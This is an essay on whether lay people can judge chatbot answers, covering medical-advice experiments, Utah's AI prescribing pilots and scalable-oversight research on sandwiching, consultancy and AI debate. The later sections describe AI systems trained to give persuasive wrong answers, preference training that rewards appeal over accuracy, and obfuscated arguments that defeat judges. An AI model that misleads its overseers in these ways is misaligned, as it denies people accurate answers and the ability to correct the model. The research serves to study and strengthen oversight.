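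Credentials for a chatbot include its maker's reputation and its scores on tests and professional exams. These usually describe the underlying model, but the user deals with a particular version, to which someone may have added documents and instructions. The altered chatbots used a well-known model from a well-known company. They were somewhat like a toxicologist with an excellent degree who had agreed to read only what a company's lawyers gave her. Exam scores also do not measure how well people do when they use the chatbot. Researchers have measured this for medical decisions.

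Jurors can learn about an expert witness's interests because a lawyer can ask her in open court who is paying her. A chatbot user can often find out which company made the model, but not what instructions it received or which documents it is using. Collins and colleagues expect powerful people to try to influence what chatbots treat as authoritative on contested subjects. Marchal and colleagues propose technical systems for tracing where information comes from, which would help most with evidence about the interests behind a chatbot's answers.

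Track records are the most promising of the five, at least for questions whose answers become known. If a chatbot suggests how to fix a printer, the user soon finds out whether the suggestion worked. Someone who has used a chatbot for years may come to trust it by going back to what worked, much as agents in Douven and Kriegeskorte's model come to trust each other.

The danger is that users extend this trust to questions whose answers they never find out. A chatbot's good record with printers is little evidence that it is right about drug interactions, just as Faloon's memory for digits was little evidence of his memory for letters. The company may also have replaced the model since the user formed an opinion of it, in which case the opinion is based on a different model's answers.

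### Whether a chatbot's answer can give knowledge

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who believes a chatbot's true answer knows that it is true. Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that they do not if their only reason for believing the answer is that it came from a chatbot. He accepts that chatbots are generally reliable, but thinks knowledge also requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false.

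He illustrates the difference with a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. It is reliable, but nobody should trust it. He makes the same point about knowledge with a lottery. A woman who concludes from the long odds that her ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she does not know it, because she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. She can come to know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which takes great care to print the right numbers.

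Pritchard thinks chatbots are like the parachute. They sometimes invent facts, and even sources to support them, then withdraw the claim as soon as a user objects. He takes this as a sign that they are indifferent to the truth, so a chatbot could always easily have given a false answer, even when its actual answer is true.

The opposing case rests on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Goldman himself proposed an influential version in 1979, and it underlies the argument by Marchal and colleagues that an AI system can track the truth without understanding it. People learn the temperature from thermometers, which have no understanding. On a simple reliabilist view, someone can likewise gain knowledge from a chatbot's true answer if the chatbot is very reliable on such questions.

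Pritchard's own discussion of trust between people gives this side some support, because it implies that a source can be worth relying on without believing what it says. He describes a schoolteacher who teaches evolution well but secretly does not believe it. He says her pupils would feel betrayed if they found out, but also that they can and should rely on what she tells them.

The lottery example is a good reason to think that a high probability of being right is not enough for knowledge, but it is less clear that every answer from a chatbot is unsafe. A chatbot could easily get the title of an obscure study wrong, but it could hardly get the capital of France wrong, because the correct answer appears in an enormous number of texts. Pritchard treats generative AI as a single source and does not measure how its errors vary with the question. His argument seems right for some questions and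 wrong for others, and a novice may not be able to tell which kind of question they have asked.

Safety also depends on which chatbot the user happened to open. A true answer about gravitational waves is less safe if the user could easily have been talking to an altered version without realising it. Collins and colleagues say there is currently no reason to think anyone would come across their altered version.

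Pritchard allows that people can still gain knowledge with a chatbot's help if they expect invented facts, look for errors and find independent support, because their belief then rests on more than trust in the chatbot. Novices face the earlier difficulty again, since finding independent support means judging another source.

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) takes a position between the two. Hila grants that language models can reliably pass on information people have already established, and that this gives users a kind of justification. But he reserves the word "knowledge" for beliefs whose holders have reflected on them. They should understand why a claim is true where they can, and otherwise consistently assess how reliable their sources are. A user who accepts a correct answer without doing either has not gained reflective knowledge.

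Hila worries that reliable chatbots will give people less reason to try to understand anything. If enough people stop trying, fewer will be able to do their jobs or their duties as citizens properly, and society will produce less of the reflective knowledge that chatbots pass on. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but a small example illustrates the loss. Someone who asks a chatbot whether last night's rice is still safe to eat may get the right answer. If the power then goes off for six hours, they may not realise that the answer could have changed unless they know that bacteria multiply in warm rice.

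## Members of the public using chatbots for medical decisions

Language models now pass medical licensing exams, but a patient who consults one has to describe the problem and then decide what to do with the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment, led from the University of Oxford, that tested how well 1,298 adults in the UK managed this.

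Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common medical problems and revised them until they agreed on what the patient should do. The five options ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. The scenarios also included irrelevant details that readers had to identify.

Each participant read one or two scenarios, chose one of the five options and named the conditions behind the choice. One group had to consult the language model GPT-4o, another Llama 3 and a third Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. An answer about conditions counted as right if it included at least one from the doctors'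 list.

Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios straight to the models, with no user involved:

| Model alone | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% |

People who used these models were much worse at naming conditions than the models alone. Whichever model they used, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right option in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right option about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so it named one in at most about 48% of cases. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

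The gap between 95% and 34% probably exaggerates what the users lost, because the scoring did not penalise wrong guesses. This favoured long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The models were also much less accurate at choosing an option, which matters more to a patient. Someone who copied GPT-4o's choice every time would have been wrong in about a third of cases.

The models are also old, since participants used them between August and October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether their users would do better too.

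### Where the right answer was lost

In the conversations, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. Averaged over the three models, 100 cases went roughly like this:

| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the whole scenario | 95 |
| The model talks to a participant | 69 |
| The participant gives a final answer | 34 or fewer |

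The first loss occurred largely because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Some users asked closed questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited how useful the model's replies could be.

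These participants had a written description, but a real patient has to notice the symptoms first and may not recognise some of them as symptoms. The woman who asked about paracetamol and warfarin had the same problem with her medical details.

The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. One model recommended calling a partial American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

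The second loss was larger and came after the model had mentioned something relevant. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were correct. Of the conditions people gave in their final answers, 38.7% were correct. People choosing at random from the suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so their own judgment added very little.

This is the most direct evidence in the experiment on whether people can tell good medical suggestions from bad ones, although some conditions in the final answers may have been people's own ideas. It makes sense that they found this hard, because a list of two or three possible causes is useful to a doctor who knows what would distinguish them, but a novice can easily choose the one that sounds most familiar.

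Some users did steer the conversation away from a mistake, and one apparently held back a piece of information to test the model's suggestions against it later. This is a clever indirect check, but it is risky with a real illness because the missing detail might be the one that shows the case is urgent.

### Tests that missed the problem

A company testing whether its chatbot is safe for patients would probably start with exam questions. Bean and colleagues selected 236 licensing-exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and the models typically scored above the 60% pass mark. But these scores poorly predicted how well people did with the same models. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the scenario right.

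The company might then try simulated patients, which are cheaper and safer. Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients did better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right option in 57.3%. But how often they named a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how often people did.

One likely reason is that a language model playing a patient writes messages that another language model handles well. Real users may get bored, leave out a symptom such as a stiff neck, or ask only about stress. Tests with real users are therefore hard to replace, even for a company that wants an accurate assessment of its product.

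### A system that asks its own questions

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, works without an untrained intermediary. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* described it in October 2026, alongside a paper in *Science*. Several AI agents work like a panel of doctors, asking about the patient, ordering tests and debating the possible diagnoses before settling on one. They choose tests by weighing what each is likely to reveal against its cost.

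The fullest figures are in a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The main test used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and a second used cases from American emergency departments:

| | Hard journal cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians | 36% with textbooks and web search, 22% without | 47% |

The comparison somewhat favours the system, because the physicians were generalists and a hospital would normally refer such hard cases to specialists or a team. A Chinese report, IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), attributes much of the improvement to the underlying models, with the best results from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and some to Microsoft's way of organising the agents.

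Even so, 83% is a remarkable score on cases this hard. It is consistent with the Oxford experiment because MAI-DxO did not depend on a patient. It generated its own questions, received answers from a simulated case and produced the diagnosis itself. Bean's participants lost most of the right answers by failing to mention something or by picking the wrong suggestion from a list, and neither could happen in the MAI-DxO test.

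The two studies' percentages can't be compared directly, because the cases, models and scoring were different. The comparison within the Oxford experiment is safer, because it tested the same models on the same scenarios with and without a user. Microsoft's study also shows that a system can do the questioning that novices did badly, at least when a simulation supplies the answers.

Bean's results with simulated patients are a reason for caution about that last condition. A person in pain may misunderstand a question, forget when a symptom started or play down how much they drink. EconoTimes reported in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) that the simulation did not establish what would happen to real patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

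Researchers at the same hospital and Harvard Medical School had already published another comparison in *Science* in April. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) illustrates it with the case of a patient who had a blood clot in the lungs and was getting worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. Using the medical records, the model correctly identified the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, as the likely cause. Here too, the model had the records and did not depend on the patient to say what was relevant.

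Medical training doesn't guarantee that a person will use a good system well. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone did better than the radiologists in either case. In another, physicians with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than physicians without one, and the model alone did better than either group. So the users' lack of medical knowledge explains only part of the gap in the Oxford experiment, because people also have to know when to accept a system's answer over their own.

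### How sure people are of a chatbot's answers

When Bean and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines how well people can judge an answer from how it sounds.

In one study, 301 Americans saw questions together with a language model's answer and explanation, and judged how likely the answer was to be right. The questions covered many subjects, from school level to professional exams and trivia, and most participants knew little about them. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old.

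A language model also has its own level of confidence in an answer, which users don't normally see. When it answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Steyvers and colleagues took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence and compared it with the participants' confidence in two ways.

Calibration is how closely confidence in the model's answers matches their accuracy, and discrimination is how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The calibration gap and the discrimination gap are the differences between the model and the user on these two measures. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 60 are right. A user who is 60% confident in every answer is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which ones to double-check. Another user, who is 95% confident in the right answers and 75% confident in the wrong ones, is badly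 overconfident, but she would know to check the 75% answers first.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

The overestimate arose partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People who assumed that chatbots are usually right would have been too confident on these questions without being far wrong in daily life. The effect of length is harder to dismiss, because it shows people treating something irrelevant as evidence.

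In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations in confident, moderate or doubtful language and at three lengths. People were more confident in the answers when the wording was more confident. When the wording matched the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed. A chatbot that says "I'm not sure" when its confidence is low therefore gives a novice a useful indirect check that requires no medical knowledge.

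This works only as well as the model's confidence reflects which of its answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) notes that confidence can match a model's average accuracy without identifying the individual mistakes. It reviews results on a scale where 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 1.0 means it separates them perfectly. The highest values are around 0.85. At that level, if you took one right and one wrong answer at random, the wrong one would have the higher confidence about 15% of the time.

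People judge medical advice partly by its content, not only by how confident it sounds. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes research in which people trusted nurses more, but the advice itself often mattered more than who gave it. They checked recommendations from humans and machines alike against their own intuitions.

Choosing advice by intuition is reasonable for familiar problems, because someone who has had many colds has decent intuitions about colds. It fails when the right advice is surprising. A person with a sudden terrible headache may find lying down in a dark room more natural than going to hospital, and would then accept the wrong one of the two replies in Bean's transcripts. People who rely on intuition also gain little from consulting a better source, since they will reject its advice when it could have corrected them.

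Teaching people about chatbots might help. *When ignorance induces reliance* (*Public Understanding of Science*, 2026) examined the role of knowledge about generative AI in health decisions, and its title links reliance to a lack of such knowledge. But although learning that chatbots sometimes invent things gives people good reason to be careful with every answer, it doesn't enable them to tell which answers are invented.

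### Utah's prescribing pilots

An institution can instead have a trained person check the system on the patient's behalf. In October 2026 Utah authorised a pilot in which an AI system run by Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne, choosing only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the pilot includes three stages of review by physicians.

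Utah already had two similar pilots for renewing existing prescriptions. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes one run by Doctronic, and TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes one run by Legion. All three begin with close review and then loosen it:

| Company | Prescriptions | Review before the prescription goes out | Review afterwards |
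|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla | New, for acne | First 100 patients | Every decision up to the 500th patient, then a weekly sample |
| Doctronic | Renewals for chronic conditions | First 250 renewals in each class of drug | About 10%, chosen at random |
| Legion | Some psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 cases, then continuing samples and audits after incidents |

Doctors don't agree that such safeguards are enough. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot in April 2026, about three months after it began. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the board's letter. A patient who asked the experts would have found that the board and the state's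 AI office disagreed.

Patients could also easily misread what the state has approved. Utah's contract with Nolla (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) relaxes certain rules for twelve months. It states that this is not an endorsement of the company's technology and bars the company from implying otherwise in its advertising.

Another clause, more useful to patients, bars Nolla's terms of service from excluding its liability for physical or medical harm caused by the AI's output. The company therefore stands to lose money if its system hurts people, which gives it a reason to look for mistakes even when nobody else is checking. In Goldman's terms, this is evidence about interests, and a patient can understand it without knowing dermatology.

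### How many mistakes a sample catches

The last stage of these pilots depends on sampling, and simple arithmetic shows how much protection that gives. If a fraction *p* of prescriptions are wrong and a physician checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose 1% of prescriptions are wrong. The chance that any one of them is fine is 0.99, and the chance that 100 in a row are fine is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The physician therefore has a 63% chance of finding a mistake. The same calculation for other numbers gives:

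| Share of prescriptions that are wrong | 20 checked | 100 checked | 500 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 64% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 39% |

Nolla's first two stages together cover 500 patients. If each has one prescription, that is enough to reveal almost any common fault, but not a rare one. If the physicians found no mistakes in 500 prescriptions, they could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 0.6%, or one in 167. A rate that high may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, but it would not be for a drug that could kill someone.

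The number of checks needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error is about three divided by the error rate. That means about 300 checks for a mistake that happens once in 100 prescriptions and 3,000 for one that happens once in 1,000.

Legion's pilot also sets a pass mark. Clinicians must agree with the system in more than 98% of the first 250 cases, which allows at most four disagreements. A system that clinicians disagreed with 3% of the time would still pass this stage by luck about one time in eight. It would almost certainly fail the next stage, which requires 99% agreement over 1,000 cases, but by then patients have already received the prescriptions.

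Checking a sample of prescriptions every week makes a physician more likely to catch a mistake over time. Suppose (the figures are invented) that Nolla's system writes 200 prescriptions a week, that two of them are wrong and that a physician checks 20 at random. The chance of catching a mistake in any one week is about 19%, so catching the first one would take five or six weeks on average. By then about 11 patients would have had the wrong treatment.

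All these figures assume that the physician recognises every mistake in the sample. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, a physician who misses half of the mistakes has a 39% chance of finding one among 100 prescriptions, rather than 63%. If the physician and the system share a misconception, as the fire commanders did, the physician won't find the resulting mistakes however large the sample is.

Random samples also often miss faults that affect only a small group. Suppose the system is reliable except with the one patient in 500 who has a rare condition that looks like acne. A random sample of 100 patients has only an 18% chance of including someone with that condition. A physician who deliberately looked for unusual cases could find the fault much faster.

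Even a good sample checks the system as a whole but leaves most patients' prescriptions unchecked. Under Doctronic's 10% rule, there is a nine in ten chance that no physician will pick a patient's incorrect renewal for review, and any review happens after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy. Legion's patients can ask for a human to review their case at any point, which would be a much better check for the individual, but they will ask only if they suspect something is wrong.

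## Non-specialists judging answers to hard science questions

The participants in the Oxford experiment might have chosen better with more time and more sources. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A (GPQA), a test that measured how well skilled people with no training in a subject can answer questions about it when they have both.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a set of 448 four-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists, who held or were working towards PhDs in the relevant field, got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified afterwards. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes on each question on average.

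Some of those correct answers were lucky. If a person can settle a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, then

score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

A score of 34% makes *k* about 12%, and a score of 65% makes it about 53%. So skilled non-specialists with half an hour and full access to the web could work out the answer to about one question in eight.

GPQA is partly a test of checking, because the non-specialists only had to tell the right answer from three wrong ones. But the question writers deliberately chose questions that are hard to look up, so the 34% is the non-specialists' accuracy on difficult science questions.

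AI models struggled with these questions at first but now answer nearly all of them correctly. Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most of the non-specialists got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when GPQA came out. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models and has archived its *GPQA Diamond* page, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated". Artificial Analysis prints the human scores of 65% and 34% beside the Diamond results, but those scores come from all 448 questions, so the comparison is rough.

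### Supervising a system that knows more than its judge

*Safetywashing* (2024) quotes Rein and colleagues' hope that GPQA would support experiments on getting truthful information from AI systems that surpass human abilities. Companies train chatbots partly by asking people which of several answers they prefer and making the preferred kind more likely. When the judges can't tell which answer is right, this training can make a system more appealing without making it more accurate, a risk that Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

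It is difficult to study how well non-specialists judge answers to hard science questions, because nobody can mark their verdicts if nobody knows the right answers. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe a way around this problem, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier under the name "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task on which an AI system does better than non-specialists but worse than specialists. The non-specialists use the system to reach verdicts they are prepared to stand by, without asking specialists or reading anything specialists have written. A specialist marks the verdicts only afterwards.

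In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, and they can't consult a clinician or the medical literature. A method that works in such experiments might also work when no specialist is good enough to judge the answers.

GPQA has an answer key, which can replace the specialist. But today's models give very few wrong answers for a judge to catch. Suppose a model answers 96 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge assesses both right and wrong answers with 80% accuracy. The judge would reject about three of the four wrong answers but also about 19 of the right ones, so most of the rejections would be mistakes. The judge would be correct more often by accepting every answer.

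### Talking to one AI system

Bowman and colleagues tried the simplest kind of help, a conversation. They hired ten people and gave half of them multiple-choice exam questions on specialised subjects. The other half answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. Everyone answered 100 questions with the help of a chatbot and 100 without. The results leave out one person from each group who did far better unaided than the rest:

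| | People alone | Chatbot alone, at its best | People with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Questions about stories | 49% | 67% | 77% |

Here people using the chatbot did better than the chatbot alone, whereas in the Oxford experiment people did worse than the model they were using. Differences between the tasks probably matter. Bowman's participants were given the whole question and the possible answers, so they could not leave out important information, such as a symptom. They also had 100 questions on which to learn how the chatbot tended to respond. Some asked it for individual facts before asking for an answer. Others asked whether each option was true or false, starting a new conversation each time. Participants came to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning.

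They also saw the correct answer after every question, which nobody supervising a more capable system could do. The feedback seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy rose by less than one percentage point between the first and second halves of the work.

The chatbot raised confidence as well as accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the confidence level of the group's combined vote was at the maximum the scoring allowed (99%), the answer was right only 81% of the time.

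In a harsher test called consultancy, researchers tell the AI adviser which answer to defend, and half the time that answer is wrong. The judge knows the answer may be wrong and can question the adviser. A judge who always accepted the adviser's answer would score 50%. Consultancy measures how well people resist an adviser that is wrong, but it is a poor measure of how useful chatbots are, because most are right far more than half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticised consultancy as a standard of comparison.

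### Two AI systems arguing opposite sides

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems defend different answers, with each trying to expose the flaws in the other's case. A judge then has to follow an argument about a flaw instead of finding the flaw alone. The proposal assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and the judges could not. Each question came with two answers, and the debaters argued for three rounds of up to 150 words each. They could quote from the story, and a program marked every quotation that matched the text.

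Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. Readers who had the stories scored 89% on questions of this kind, so debate almost made up for not having the text. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. When judges were wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations.

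Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive by having them write several arguments and use the most convincing one. With an AI judge, this made verdicts more accurate after debates and less accurate after consultancy. More persuasive arguments seem to help the judge when an opponent argues the other side, at least when the opponent can quote the text.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, both among people who accepted the scientific consensus and among those who were sceptical of it. When a single adviser disagreed with the judge, accuracy among people who had started with mainstream views fell from 66% to 53%, because the adviser talked some of them out of correct beliefs.

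In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments, including mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over a true and a false statement about one of them. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic.

| | With one adviser | With a debate |
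|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues: stories the judge can't read | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*: COVID-19 | 63% → 59% (adviser disagrees with judge) | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues: little-known science | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

The last result is weaker than the rise of 16 points suggests. The judges who saw a debate happened to start well below the 50% that guessing would give, and they finished only eight points above it. The final percentages fit 53 correct judges out of 92 after a debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. So this experiment gives fair evidence that people judge better after a debate than before it, but poor evidence that a debate helps them more than hearing one adviser.

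Several variations had no clear effect. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related statement instead of the one under debate, 58% of judges were right, which could easily be chance. Judges who discussed the debate in groups afterwards became no more accurate (63% before the discussion, 62% after). People who read the debate and then discussed it with two AI systems ended up only slightly more accurate than they began. Combining separate verdicts worked better. In a vote that gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it.

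Debate probably worked so well in Khan's experiment mainly because debaters could quote the story. A judge who hasn't read it can still see when only one side has a genuine sentence from it. Khan and colleagues note that without verified quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. Carro's debaters had no hidden text to quote from, so judges mostly had to decide whose account sounded more likely. Confidence was also a better guide in Khan's experiment, where judges who were at least 75% sure were right 94% of the time, compared with 74% in Carro's. But the judges also differed, as Khan's had been trained and selected, while Carro's each saw a single debate.

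Earlier work reviewed by Carro and colleagues had similar results. When AI systems act as judges, debate helps if the debaters can read a text that the judge can't. Without that advantage, debate is not reliably better than asking the judge directly. One recent study found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Style can also sway a judge. Liu and colleagues had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side also used a rhetorical trick: jargon, padding, a logical fallacy or an early claim that it kept returning to. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, because the researchers kept only debates in which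 the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

People were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63% against 41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to the order, but the order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the two in which the truthful side spoke second may simply have been harder. People who mentioned physical evidence when they explained their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This doesn't prove that looking for such evidence makes people more accurate, but it fits what happened with Khan's quotations.

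The woman who asked about paracetamol and warfarin could set up a debate between two chatbots, with one arguing that the tablets are safe for her and the other that they aren't. She could make both quote the leaflets that came with her medicines, and check the quotations herself. If one side quotes a warning about regular use and the other has no reply, she has learned something without judging any pharmacology. If neither can quote a line that fits her case, she can only compare how convincing the arguments sounded, and she shouldn't rely on that.

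### Critics, and answers written to be checked

A critic looks for flaws in one answer without defending another. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries of texts with AI-written critiques than without them.

Finding mistakes in a summary takes little specialist knowledge, and Recchia and colleagues think harder subjects need separate tests. They also point out that most studies of oversight record only whether the judge reached the right verdict. A judge may reject a faulty solution because of a step that was correct, and a judge who is right by luck won't be right reliably. The group's collection of flawed solutions covers medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, and includes specialists' notes on what is wrong with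 each one. Researchers can use it to check whether a critic has found the real error.

Another approach is to make the answers easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a "helpful" AI system to write correct solutions to school mathematics problems, a "sneaky" one to write convincing wrong solutions, and a weaker one to tell the two apart. The helpful system's solutions became easier to follow than those of a system trained only to be correct, but slightly fewer of them were right.

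Giving up some accuracy can be worthwhile if it makes a system's mistakes easier for users to spot. Suppose one system is right 95 times in 100 and its users can't spot any of its mistakes, while another is right 90 times in 100 and its users catch eight of its ten mistakes. Users of the second system are left with two undetected errors, compared with five for the first.

Relying on stated reasons works less well where good judgment is hard to put into words. The dermatologists described earlier diagnosed skin diseases less well when they had to start from a written list of signs. Recchia and colleagues raise a similar worry about debate. If a system can recognise the right answer but can't explain why, training it to persuade a judge may push it towards an answer that is easier to defend.

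### Whether checking is easier than producing

All these methods depend on it being easier to recognise or criticise an answer than to come up with one, an assumption that Khan and colleagues state explicitly.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to make 8,633 could try the prime numbers in order, and would reach 89 on the 24th try. Someone who has been told that the answer is 89 × 97 needs to do only one multiplication. Similarly, a debater may take days to find the sentence in a long book that settles a question, but anyone with a searchable copy can confirm in seconds that the sentence is there. Checking that it means what the debater says it means may require reading the chapter.

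To confirm by trial division that 8,641 is prime, a person has to try all 24 primes below its square root, which is as much work as answering the question from scratch. Claims that something doesn't exist often take this much work to check. If a chatbot says that no study has found a harmful interaction between two drugs, a user who spends an hour looking for such a study and finds none still can't be sure that none exists.

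GPQA questions are hard for non-specialists to check because recognising the right answer takes much the same knowledge as working it out. The usual assumption that checking is easier than solving compares the two tasks for the same person. A chemist may well find it easier to check a colleague's explanation of a reaction than to think of one, but a lawyer with no training in chemistry can't do either.

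Debate and critique try to break a hard science question into smaller ones that a non-specialist can answer, such as whether a sentence appears in a paper or whether two figures agree. They help only to the extent that the smaller questions settle the original one. Since 2020, researchers have worried about "obfuscated arguments", long arguments containing a mistake that neither debater can locate. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show the judge why.

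*Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides what an AI system has learned into documented facts, which users can compare with a source, and habits of reasoning, which have no such source. Tools that look up and cite documents deal only with the facts, and the paper cites a finding that specialised legal tools of this kind still gave false information in 17% to 34% of queries. The division is about right for novices but a little too sharp for specialists, who can often follow reasoning that a system has written out.

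AI has also changed how long it takes to write a report compared with checking one. A chatbot can write a report with 50 references in a few minutes. A reader who spends five minutes on each reference will need more than four hours, and will still not have checked the relative weight given to them.

### AI systems that check AI systems

Another AI system could check the 50 references instead. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, tested how well AI checkers do this kind of work. They took 718 short claims, such as that one protein activates another, from databases that specialists maintain. The checkers searched the scientific literature and marked each claim true, false or uncertain.

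The better checkers agreed with the specialists about 70% to 85% of the time on three sets of biology claims, but the best agreed on 52% of 85 claims about atomic nuclei. Two general-purpose systems, Claude Code and Codex, agreed on only about a fifth of the nuclear claims, mainly because they answered "uncertain" to most of them, which is reasonable when evidence is hard to find. A checker called FIRE answered "uncertain" to only 12% and agreed with the specialists on 8%, so it was wrong on the other 80%. Calling every claim true would have scored 91%, because 77 of the 85 were true. FIRE probably treated a failure to find evidence as evidence against the claim, a mistake that Ai and colleagues also saw in simpler checkers.

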